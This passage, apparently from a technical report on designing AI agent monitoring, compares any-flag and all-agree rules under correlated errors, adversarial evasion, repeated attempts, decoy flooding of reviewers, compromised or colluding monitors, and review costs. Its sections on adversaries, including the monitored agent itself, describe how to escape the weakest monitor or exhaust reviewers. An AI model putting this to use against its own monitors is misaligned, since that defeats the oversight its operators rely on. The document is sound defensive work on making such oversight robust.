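Correlation can differ between harmful and harmless actions, and each rule benefits from it on only one of the two. The any-flag rule works best when the monitors miss different harmful actions but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. The all-agree rule works best in the opposite case, when they catch the same harmful actions but raise false alarms on different harmless ones. If φ were 0.4 on harmful actions and 0 on harmless ones, the all-agree rule would catch 70 harmful actions with only 100 false alarms.

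These figures keep the thresholds fixed. The rules can also be compared at the same alarm budget, using the two weaker monitors from the previous section, whose scores average 2 for harmful actions and 0 for harmless ones. If their scores correlate at 0.4 within each group, then at a 1% budget the detection rate falls from 49% to 44% for the any-flag rule, from 58% to 48% for the all-agree rule, and from 69% to 53% for adding the scores. One monitor alone still catches 37%. Correlation therefore removes more than half of the gain from the second monitor under the all-agree rule, and it shrinks that rule's lead over the any-flag rule from nine points to about four.

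### The effective number of monitors

With more than two monitors, it helps to ask how many independent monitors would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Suppose k monitors each err at rate p and every pair has the same φ. The share of monitors that err on a case then varies from case to case with a variance of p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)φ). For m independent monitors, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of monitors:

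m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

At φ = 0.4, two monitors are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones, five to 1.92 and ten to 2.17. As k grows, the effective number approaches an upper limit of 1/φ, which is 2.5 here.

The same formula also applies when monitors' scores are added. If the scores of the monitors in the example above correlate at 0.4, a very large panel of them catches about 80% of harmful actions at a 1% budget, while five independent monitors would catch 98%.

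The effective number describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to the any-flag and all-agree rules. Those rules depend on how often all the monitors err together, which the average φ does not determine when there are three or more monitors.

### Why monitors err together

Errors can correlate even when the monitors have nothing in common. Suppose 25 of the company's 100 harmful actions are subtle and 75 are plain. Each monitor misses 16 subtle actions and 4 plain ones, and within each group the monitors' misses are independent. Both monitors then miss about 10 subtle actions and almost no plain ones, whereas they would both miss only 4 actions if all 100 were equally hard to catch. The resulting φ of 0.4 comes entirely from some actions being harder to catch than others.

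Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that the difficulty of the requests explained most of the shared failures among seven safeguards for a chatbot. They tested whether they could get answers to 100 harmful requests past each safeguard. The average correlation (φ) between two safeguards' failures was 0.585, excluding one guard model that blocked nearly everything. It fell to 0.171 after they controlled for how easily each request succeeded with no safeguard. They adapted the prompts to each safeguard, so these figures measure whether safeguards failed on the same requests, not on identical prompts.

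Training on the same data is another cause of correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on one set of house prices and found that the errors of all of them were positively correlated, most strongly between similar algorithms. They also trained eight versions of one model, each without a different input variable, and the errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. When they fine-tuned language models on one collection of financial news, correlations were more widespread than among their image classifiers. They attribute this to the language models' common architecture.

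Monitors that share a base model inherit that model's errors. The clearest cases are successive releases of the same model. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions. After controlling for preferences for particular answer letters, Ali found only a marginal tendency for groups of questions to be missed together, and tied it mainly to two pairs of near-duplicate models, one of them Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

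Similar fine-tuning is another plausible cause of correlated errors, but there is less evidence for it. Most developers train their models on human ratings of answers, which could push the models towards the same habits. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a related idea by fine-tuning three small models with reinforcement learning. The average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was short, so the much longer training that commercial models receive could still have an effect.

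Monitors can also share a prompt or an input. Ali found that one model's answers to different questions were right or wrong together when the questions shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. Ali did not test pairs of monitors, but two monitors with the same worked examples could plausibly pick up the same bias. A shared input causes shared errors more directly. If two monitors check a payment against the same invoice and the invoice is wrong, both will approve the wrong payment, however different the models are. An adversary can exploit this kind of shared weakness.

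### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, covering more than 350 models. It uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

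Models from the same company agreed more on their wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though there was no publicly stated link between the two models.

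The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't be used as φ in the formula above. For monitors that answer only yes or no, the same measure would always be 100%, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ itself. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The judges erred on 28% to 36% of items, and φ averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. By the formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average φ could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

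All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If the judges were monitors combined under the any-flag rule, they would miss exactly those 51 items. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000. Between two and three independent judges with the same average error rate would all be wrong as often as these nine were, so the effective number was a fair guide here.

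The judges all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 99.99% of the time. This matters most for the all-agree rule, because developers who require unanimity believe that a unanimous panel is almost never wrong. Majority voting was barely more accurate than the best single judge (72.0% of items versus 71.8%), whereas a majority of independent judges would have been right on about 94%.

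Some of these items are ambiguous, but that can't account for most of the result. A judge that "errs" on an ambiguous item may only be siding with a large minority of the annotators. Yet on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still had an effective number of only 2.67. Kohli also found effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar datasets, and 1.99 when the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers.

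Hossain and colleagues found somewhat weaker correlation among ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. On 1,133 pairs, the average error correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. On pairs about safety, they were equivalent to 2.89.

Three of the strongest commercial models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of the general pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. This isn't a reason to use weaker judges, because the stronger models make far fewer errors, even though they share a larger proportion of them. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, two such models both err on about 4.8% of pairs. Two of the small models, with an error rate of about 34% and a correlation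 of 0.20, both err on about 16%.

The highest correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The error correlations for the three pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent models. However, part of the correlation comes from Spiro's definition of error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake.

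None of these four studies tested monitors on AI agents. The models answered questions, compared short texts or made forecasts. An agent's monitor may have to find one bad command in a long record of ordinary work, and these results don't show whether that makes shared errors more or less common. The judges' error rates were also far higher than the false-alarm rate a useful monitor could have. The studies pool all types of error, but the choice between the any-flag and all-agree rules depends on misses and false alarms separately. The φ of 0.4 in the running example, which is close to Kohli's average, is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate for agent monitors.

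The value of φ also depends on the thresholds. If two monitors have normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.4, φ is about 0.23 for misses when each monitor misses 20% of harmful actions. For false alarms, φ is only about 0.08 when each monitor has a 1% false alarm rate, because extreme scores coincide less often than moderate ones. The lower φ would help the all-agree rule, but the company would still get nearly 900 false alarms a day, compared with 100 if the errors were independent.

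### Measuring φ on harmful and harmless actions

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no significant difference in performance between GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitors for scheming, in which an agent secretly works against its users. Three monitors with equal scores could miss the same cases or entirely different ones, so comparing their accuracy does not show how correlated their errors are.

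To find out, a developer runs both monitors on the same labelled actions, at the thresholds they will have in use. For the harmful actions, the developer counts those that both monitors miss (a), that only A misses (b), that only B misses (c) and that neither misses (d). Then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With 1,000 harmful actions, the running example would give a = 104, b = 96, c = 96 and d = 704, so φ = (104 × 704 − 96 × 96) / 160,000 = 0.4. The developer repeats the calculation on harmless actions, counting false alarms instead of misses.

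Calculating φ over harmful and harmless cases together gives a misleading figure. Suppose a test set is half harmful and half harmless, and the company's monitors have unrelated errors within each half. Over the whole set, φ between their flags is about 0.65, because both flag the harmful half more often. φ between their errors is closer to the true value of zero but is still about 0.10, because both err more often on the harmful half. A developer who put 0.10 into the formula would expect about 1,090 false alarms a day from the all-agree rule instead of 100.

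The correlation between two monitors' errors, φ, is hard to measure precisely on harmful actions because there are few examples. Of the 52 real overeager actions Anthropic had, its monitors would both miss about two if their errors were unrelated and about five if φ were 0.4. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. φ is easier to measure for false alarms because the developer can draw harmless actions from ordinary traffic. On 10,000 harmless actions, unrelated errors would produce about one joint false alarm, and a φ of 0.4 would produce about 41. Someone should check the joint flags by hand, since a few of the flagged actions may be harmful.

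If the monitors have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula:

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They also point out that φ cannot reach 1 unless the two monitors' rates are equal. In the StepShield comparison from the previous section, the language-model judge had a false alarm rate of 5.6% and StaticGuard had one of 78%. Even if StaticGuard flagged every harmless action that the judge flagged, φ would be only 0.13. A φ that low suggests the monitors are nearly independent, but an all-agree rule would keep all of the judge's false alarms in this case. The four counts are therefore more informative than φ alone.

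In larger panels, an average correlation can hide a group of monitors that share a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues changed the correct labels in a test set so that judges strongly biased towards one answer position would be wrong together. The majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. As a result, the panel's effective number of judges, as calculated by the formula, rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

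A φ measured on ordinary cases may also reveal little about cases that someone has tampered with. Zanolini used twelve monitors to check payments, with four small models on each of three sources of evidence. How often a pair of monitors failed together on ordinary payments did not predict how often it failed together on manipulated ones. In the second of two experiments, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.11.

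It is safest to also run the complete combination on one test set. Alotaibi and Ahmed used measurements of each safeguard alone to estimate that their seven safeguards together would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

### Which kinds of diversity help

There is only weak evidence that using monitors from different developers reduces shared errors. In Kohli's panel, φ averaged 0.389 for pairs of judges from different families and was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different providers and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three panels that mixed model families spotted false statements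 more consistently than single models did, but none beat the best single model.

Jha compared pairs drawn from 24 monitors for backdoored code, which came from nine model families. Pairing a monitor with one from another family detected no more than pairing it with an equally capable one from its own family. In an earlier pool of 22 monitors, agreement was significantly higher within families, but the difference was no longer significant after Jha added two more models. The test could still have missed a small benefit from mixing families.

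Giving monitors **different inputs** is the best-supported way to reduce correlated errors. In Zanolini's experiments, monitors from all four model families approved fraudulent payments when they read a forged source, while monitors that read other sources still caught the fraud. This is partly by design, since a document can't mislead a monitor that never receives it. But all twelve monitors also read the agent's own explanation of the payment, and no text placed there reliably persuaded any of them to approve a fraud. Across both kinds of error, the rank correlation between sharing a source and failing together was about 0.70, compared with 0.01 for sharing a model family.

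Monitors with separate sources still shared false alarms. Misleading text in the agent's explanation made many of the small models block correct payments, whichever source they read. These false alarms almost stopped when Zanolini hid the explanation. A developer who wants diverse inputs therefore has to check for any field that all the monitors still receive.

Varying the prompts and training can improve a combination of monitors, at least when the monitors are weak. In *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, Koran, Yun and colleagues (2026) built 12 monitors from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying the prompts and the fine-tuning. Diverse combinations detected more sabotaged code than single monitors or repeated copies of one monitor. According to Jha, the best diverse trio gained 2.4 times as much as a trio of identical monitors. Koran and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear, so the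 result does not show that the gain came from training on different labels. Li and colleagues' results make it plausible that monitors trained on the same labels would share more errors, but their study did not test monitors.

Kohli also changed the prompts, which had no effect on the effective number. Kohli gave each new wording to all nine judges, so the experiment did not test whether giving different judges different prompts would help. Asking every judge to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.456.

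**Combining internal and external signals** is promising but has not been tested directly on agents. A probe uses the agent's activations, which a monitor reading the agent's text does not have. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. On long agent tasks involving sabotage, the best probes outperformed text-based monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. This shows that the internal signal is useful, but not how far the probes' misses overlap with those of the text monitors. Alotaibi and Ahmed did compare probes with other safeguards, but on requests to a chatbot. They found no pair that clearly shared more failures than two runs of the same attack without any safeguard. Pairs that included a probe had φ values in the same range as the other pairs, again excluding the guard model.

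Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation between errors most reliably. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of commercial models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges. But the panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel was right on 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three.

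Jha's results explain why low correlation can be a poor guide to choosing which monitors to combine. Two good monitors agree partly because both recognise the real backdoors, while two bad ones disagree because they make different errors. Jha split the agreement between monitors' scores on backdoored code into two parts, one due to how detectable each backdoor was and the other due to the monitors' own errors. These parts correlated in opposite directions with the benefit of combining monitors, so total agreement predicted almost none of that benefit. Jha then chose panels of three monitors, giving low agreement increasing weight, and tested them on new attacks. Their detection score (1 is perfect and random scoring gets 0.05) stayed at 0.72 for small weights and fell to 0.07 when low agreement was the only criterion. The best single monitor scored 0.73.

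A more useful test of a second monitor than φ is how many of the first monitor's misses it catches and how many false alarms it adds. A monitor that flags at random has a φ of 0 with every other monitor but would fail this test.

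## Adversaries who target the weakest monitor

The errors in the previous sections are accidents in which the monitors miss harmful actions that are hard to recognise. An adversary deliberately chooses actions that the monitors are likely to get wrong. The adversary may be an outsider, a user or the agent itself.

The all-agree rule raises an alert only if every monitor flags an action, so an adversary needs to evade just one monitor and will choose the weakest. Under the any-flag rule, the adversary has to evade all of them with the same action.

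### Escaping one monitor or all of them

Suppose an adversary's attempts escape monitor A 5% of the time and monitor B 40% of the time. How often they escape the pair depends on how much the two sets of escapes overlap.

| Overlap between the escapes | Any-flag: escapes both | All-agree: escapes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% + 40% = 45% |
| Unrelated | 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 43% |
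| Full (whatever escapes A also escapes B) | 5% | 40% |

The adversary gets past the all-agree pair at least 40% of the time and past the any-flag pair at most 5% of the time. For any number of monitors, the escape rate is at least the weakest monitor's under the all-agree rule and at most the strongest monitor's under the any-flag rule. Adding B to A under the all-agree rule makes escape at least eight times as likely as with A alone. Adding it under the any-flag rule can't make escape more likely, but it still adds false alarms.

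Counting on the 2% would be rash, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. A low φ doesn't rule out a large overlap, because when escape rates differ this much, φ is only 0.28 even with full overlap.

This example uses fixed thresholds and gives both rules the same alarm budget of 1%. The all-agree rule did better than the any-flag rule when harm showed in both monitors' scores. But if an adversary makes a harmful action look harmless to one monitor, harm shows only in the other's score, and the all-agree rule catches only 8% of harmful actions, against 29% for the any-flag rule. If the adversary can make the action look harmless to both monitors, any rule catches only the 1% it would flag by accident.

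With those figures, the all-agree rule loses its advantage at low false alarm rates once about a third of harmful actions come from adversaries who can hide from one monitor. A developer may not know what that share is. Most of the real harmful actions available for testing are accidents, like the ones in Anthropic's test of its command monitor, so the 83% detection rate in that test is a poor guide to how often deliberate attempts would escape.

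### Repeated attempts

An adversary who fails may try again. If each attempt escapes with probability e, the attempts are unrelated and nothing stops the adversary, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − e)ᵐ

| Attempts | Any-flag, unrelated escapes (e = 2%) | Any-flag, full overlap (e = 5%) | All-agree, lowest possible (e = 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 40% |
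| 3 | 6% | 14% | 78% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The any-flag rule only delays an adversary with unlimited attempts, who needs 50 attempts on average if each has a 2% chance of success (e = 2%) and 2.5 if each has a 40% chance (e = 40%).

The number of attempts an adversary gets depends on what happens after a monitor catches one. If the first alert ends the agent's run or closes the user's account, the adversary has one attempt and the first row applies. If an alert only blocks the action, the adversary can try again. Under Claude Code's limits on blocked actions, an adversary would get roughly three to twenty attempts before a person looked.

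The formula can err in either direction. If 5% of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed attack gains nothing. But an adversary who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts. Explaining refusals helps honest agents but also gives dishonest ones information about the monitors.

A harsh response is practical only if false alarms are rare, which favours the all-agree rule. If the errors of the company's two monitors are unrelated, stopping the agent after every alert would interrupt harmless work about 19,900 times a day under the any-flag rule and about 100 times under the all-agree rule. The company might therefore allow an adversary one attempt under the all-agree rule but twenty under the any-flag rule. In the example with escape rates of 5% and 40%, the adversary would then succeed 40% to 45% of the time under the all-agree rule and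 33% to 64% under the any-flag rule, so the any-flag rule would lose most of its advantage.

The company could block an action if either monitor flags it, but stop the agent only if both do. If escapes from the two monitors are unrelated, each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through, a 57% chance of getting the agent stopped, and a 41% chance of being blocked while leaving the agent free to try again. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, its chance of success is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.57), or about 3.4%. With full overlap, the chance is 7.7%. The company would still need to limit the number of blocks, because an adversary who can reliably escape B would never be flagged by both monitors and could keep trying to escape A.

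Some adversaries need to succeed more than once. If a theft takes three separate actions and a single alert would expose it, all three must escape detection. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 0.4³ = 6.4% when each action has a 40% chance of escaping, and less than one in 100,000 when each has a 2% chance. They are probably not independent, though, since an adversary who has found something that works will use it again.

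### Forced false alarms

An adversary may also want to trigger alerts, for example to overwhelm the people who review them or to get an innocent person blocked or accused. The any-flag rule is weaker against this adversary because fooling one monitor is enough to raise an alert. If harmless decoys can trigger monitor A 5% of the time and monitor B 40% of the time, they raise an alert at least 40% of the time under the any-flag rule and at most 5% of the time under the all-agree rule. This is the reverse of the figures in the first table.

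MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers this kind of flooding, including flooding an AI agent's reviewers with minor events that require a human decision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates such an attack, in which the adversary hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. A language model gives each action of a coding agent a risk score, and a reviewer checks the actions that score above a threshold. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%.

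With a low threshold, the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, who approved the malicious action 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a higher threshold, it sent 26%, and the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. The success rate then rose to about 80% by about 250 actions, matching the highest rate with the low threshold. Turan assumed how the reviewer's performance would decline rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

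If decoys trigger one monitor 5% of the time and the other 40% of the time, independently, the any-flag rule raises an alert for 43% of decoys and the all-agree rule for 2%. To use up the simulated reviewer's 25 reliable reviews, an adversary needs about 58 decoys under the any-flag rule and 1,250 under the all-agree rule. An any-flag system can therefore flag an attack correctly and still fail to stop it if the adversary has already used up the reliable reviews.

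False alarms can also lead to misses more slowly. When a detection rule produces too many false alarms, security teams usually add an exclusion so that the rule ignores some activity they believe is harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined such exclusions in collections of detection rules. An attacker could satisfy 64% of those based on file paths with no extra effort, and another 33% after obtaining the required privileges. An adversary who keeps triggering a monitor may therefore get its owners to weaken it, and it stays weaker after the false alarms stop.

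Blocking an innocent user takes even less effort because no reviewer has to make a mistake. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that make a language model's safeguards reject legitimate users' requests.

### Apple's design against false accusations

In August 2021 Apple published a design for detecting known images of child sexual abuse in photos that users upload to iCloud. After an alert, Apple would have closed the user's account and reported the user to a child safety organisation. A forger who could trigger an alert might ruin an innocent person, so Apple required several checks to agree.

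The checks relied on perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a code that a program computes from a picture in such a way that a resized or cropped copy gets the same code. Apple (2021) describes four steps:

1. The user's device computes a hash called NeuralHash for each photo and compares it with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images. Neither the device nor Apple learns the result at this point.
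2. Apple's servers can decrypt the matches only after the account passes a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30.
3. A second, independent hash checks low-resolution versions of the matching photos.
4. If the second hash confirms the match, human reviewers look at those versions and decide whether to report the account.

The threshold of 30 matches protects against accidental flags. When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list, it found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of falsely flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If false matches were independent, a library would need almost six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. But they may not be independent, because a perceptual hash gives near-copies the same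 code, so 30 versions of one photo could all match falsely.

Requiring 30 matches does little against a forger. All 30 come from the same hash, so someone who can make one harmless picture match can make 30. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that an attacker might learn how NeuralHash works by reverse-engineering the software on Apple's devices. Apple chose the second hash to reject pictures altered to fool the first. A forger would have to fool both hashes and a human reviewer with the same picture.

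The second hash helps only if forgeries made for NeuralHash don't usually fool it too. Educated Guesswork lists the secrecy of the hash list among Apple's protections, alongside the second hash and human review. Secrecy makes forgery harder because a forger first needs to know which hashes to match.

Requiring agreement leads to missed detections. In Apple's design, an account with 20 known abuse images would never have reached the second hash. Educated Guesswork also observes that the design assumes nobody seriously tries to evade it. Requiring agreement makes sense for Apple, which was mainly guarding against false accusations. A developer who expects an agent to hide its actions can't copy the design, because the main concern there is missed detections.

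Apple never launched the checks, so nobody found out how well they would have worked. It paused the plan after criticism and abandoned it in December 2022, according to CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022). In *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, Pitz reprints an August 2023 letter in which Apple explains the decision. Most of Apple's objections concern privacy, security and the danger that governments would demand scanning for other content. Apple also mentions innocent people caught by other platforms' scanning systems for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

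Two people later sued Apple over missed detections, saying it had failed to stop the spread of abuse images on iCloud. A US judge dismissed the case in July 2026, finding that no existing law requires companies to look for such images, according to CNN's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

### Compromised monitors

The monitors discussed so far were honest, even when an adversary fooled them, but a monitor can also help the adversary. Someone may have tampered with its training or software, or it may be a language model that cooperates with the agent it should be checking. Such a monitor can withhold warranted flags or raise false ones.

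How many compromised monitors a system can survive follows from counting. Suppose c of n monitors are compromised, the others are always right, and an alert needs k flags. If the compromised monitors stay silent on a harmful action, the n − c honest ones have to supply all k flags, which they can do if c is at most n − k. If the compromised monitors flag a harmless action, they raise a false alert only if there are at least k of them, so the system survives up to k − 1. For five monitors:

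| Flags needed (k) | Silent monitors survived (n − k) | Falsely flagging monitors survived (k − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-flag) | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 (all-agree) | 0 | 4 |

If an alert requires k flags from n monitors, the rule can tolerate k − 1 compromised monitors before they can force an alert by themselves, and n − k before they can block one. These two numbers always add up to n − 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The any-flag and all-agree rules are the two extremes, because a single compromised monitor can raise an alert at will under the any-flag rule and can prevent every alert under the all-agree rule. To stop f compromised monitors from doing either, a system needs at least 2f + 1 monitors and a rule that requires f + 1 flags. Requiring two flags out of three therefore protects against one compromised monitor, but no rule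 for two monitors can.

Real monitors also make mistakes without being compromised, so a system that survives the loss of one may still work less well than before. Suppose the company adds a third monitor like its first two, with unrelated errors, and requires two flags. The system catches about 90 of the 100 harmful actions a day and raises about 300 false alarms. If one monitor stops flagging, the other two become an all-agree pair, with 64 detections and 100 false alarms. Under the original all-agree rule, the same failure would have reduced detections to zero. If one monitor flags everything, the other two become an any-flag pair, with 96 detections and 19,898 false alarms.

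Even the best rule fails once half the monitors are compromised. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) proves this for networks of equally good sensors with unrelated errors, where the central station doesn't know which sensors are compromised. The worst the compromised sensors can do is invert every report. With the company's rates, an honest monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and an inverted one flags 20% and 99%. If half are inverted, a report chosen at random is a flag 50% of the time, whether the action is harmful or harmless. The flags then contain no information, so the central station can only decide from the base rate.

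A developer may be able to identify compromised monitors from their track records. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) reviews methods that compare each sensor's past reports with the network's final decisions and ignore sensors that disagree too often. One method, which used majority voting, could exclude an attacker with more than 95% probability when attackers made up less than 40% of the network, and it almost never excluded honest sensors.

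This method would backfire under either extreme rule, because a compromised monitor determines the final decision. If it withholds its flags under the all-agree rule, no alert is raised, so its reports always match the outcome and the honest monitors that flagged the action appear wrong. The same happens under the any-flag rule if it raises false flags. Monitors' reports have to be compared with the majority's decision or, better, with cases that people have checked.

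A dishonest monitor is also hard to detect when harm is rare. In the running example, a monitor that never flags harmful actions but otherwise behaves normally differs from an honest one on about 80 of a million actions a day. Its overall record would look almost perfect, so a developer has to test it on known harmful actions, including some that it can't recognise as tests.

All these counts assume that an adversary has to compromise each monitor separately. Apple addressed this problem when it planned a list of hashes of abuse images that it could not inspect itself. It would have accepted a hash only if at least two child safety organisations under different governments had submitted it independently, because a single government could coerce every organisation under it. AI monitors that share a base model or supplier can likewise be compromised together. If two of three monitors run on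 the same tampered model, requiring two flags out of three gives no protection, since both can fail to flag the same harmful action.

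## The cost of human review

An alert sent to a person takes up working time, most of it spent on harmless actions, whereas an alert that blocks a command may only make the agent retry once. In the running example with unrelated errors, reviewers would receive 19,994 alerts a day under the any-flag rule, of which 96 would be correct. Under the all-agree rule they would receive 164, of which 64 would be correct and 100 (61%) would be false.

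### Why most alerts are false

The cause, as before, is that harmful actions are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. These include ten records from each of two attempted break-ins, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack.

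- A detector that flags all 20, and also one harmless record in 100,000, raises about 10 false alarms. Two-thirds of its alarms are correct.
- If it flags only 70% of the attack records, 58% of its alarms are still correct.
- If it flags all 20 but also one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and 2% of its alarms are correct.

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be. The same is true of the company's monitors. Catching all 100 harmful actions instead of 80 would raise a monitor's precision from 0.8% to 1.0%, while halving its false alarm rate would raise it to 1.6%.

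Because harmful actions are rare, unflagged actions also look safe even if the monitor is poor. Without a monitor, 99.99% of the company's actions are harmless, so a vendor's claim that 99.99% of unflagged actions are harmless is no evidence that the monitor works.

Test sets understate the share of flags that are false alarms, because harmful cases are far more common in them than in real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns that precision on a benchmark, and any score calculated from it, is a poor guide to how a monitor will behave in use. StepShield's language-model judge had a precision of about 60% on a test set where 8.1% of cases were harmful. With the same detection and false alarm rates at the company's base rate, its precision would be 0.17%.

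Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate one false alarm for every correct one, and considered even that generous. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people would have stopped trusting the system at that rate. Axelsson also cites advice from 1948 that burglars should deal with an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reported that often more than 95% of an intrusion detection system's alarms were false, and that few researchers had run experiments on how this affects analysts. The share of false alarms is 61% under the company's all-agree rule, which exceeds Axelsson's limit of half, and 99.5% under its any-flag rule, which is also above the 95% level in *Cry Wolf*.

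### The price of an extra catch

A developer can compare the rules by adding up what they cost:

total cost = missed harms × cost of a miss + alerts × cost of a review

Suppose a review takes five minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so each review costs $5. The daily totals then depend on what a missed harmful action costs:

| | Missed | Alerts | Total if a miss costs $1,000 | Total if a miss costs $10,000 |
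|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitors | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All-agree | 36 | 164 | $36,820 | $360,820 |
| One monitor | 20 | 10,079 | $70,395 | $250,395 |
| Any-flag | 4 | 19,994 | $103,970 | $139,970 |

The any-flag rule costs more than having no monitors if a miss costs $1,000, but it is by far the cheapest option if a miss costs $10,000.

Moving from the all-agree rule to the any-flag rule adds 32 catches and 19,830 alerts, or about 620 alerts per extra catch. At five minutes per review, each extra catch takes about 52 hours of work and costs $3,100. The any-flag rule is worth using if a miss costs more than that, and the all-agree rule is better if a miss costs less. Using one monitor alone is never the cheapest choice here, because moving from all-agree to one monitor adds about 620 reviews per extra catch, and so does moving from one monitor to any-flag. The 64 catches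 made under the all-agree rule take fewer than three reviews each.

Correlated errors do not change the price if φ is the same for harmful and harmless actions. The rules differ only on split verdicts, and two monitors that both err at rate p split on a share of cases equal to:

2p(1 − p)(1 − φ)

If φ is the same for harmful and harmless actions, the factor (1 − φ) reduces extra catches and extra false alarms by the same proportion, so the number of reviews per extra catch doesn't change. With φ at 0.4, the any-flag rule catches 19 more harmful actions than the all-agree rule and adds about 11,900 alerts, which is still about 620 reviews per extra catch. If φ differs between the two groups, that number is multiplied by about (1 − φ for harmless actions) / (1 − φ for harmful actions). With the values for normally distributed scores from the section on correlated errors, 0.08 for false alarms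 and 0.23 for misses, each extra catch requires about 740 reviews.

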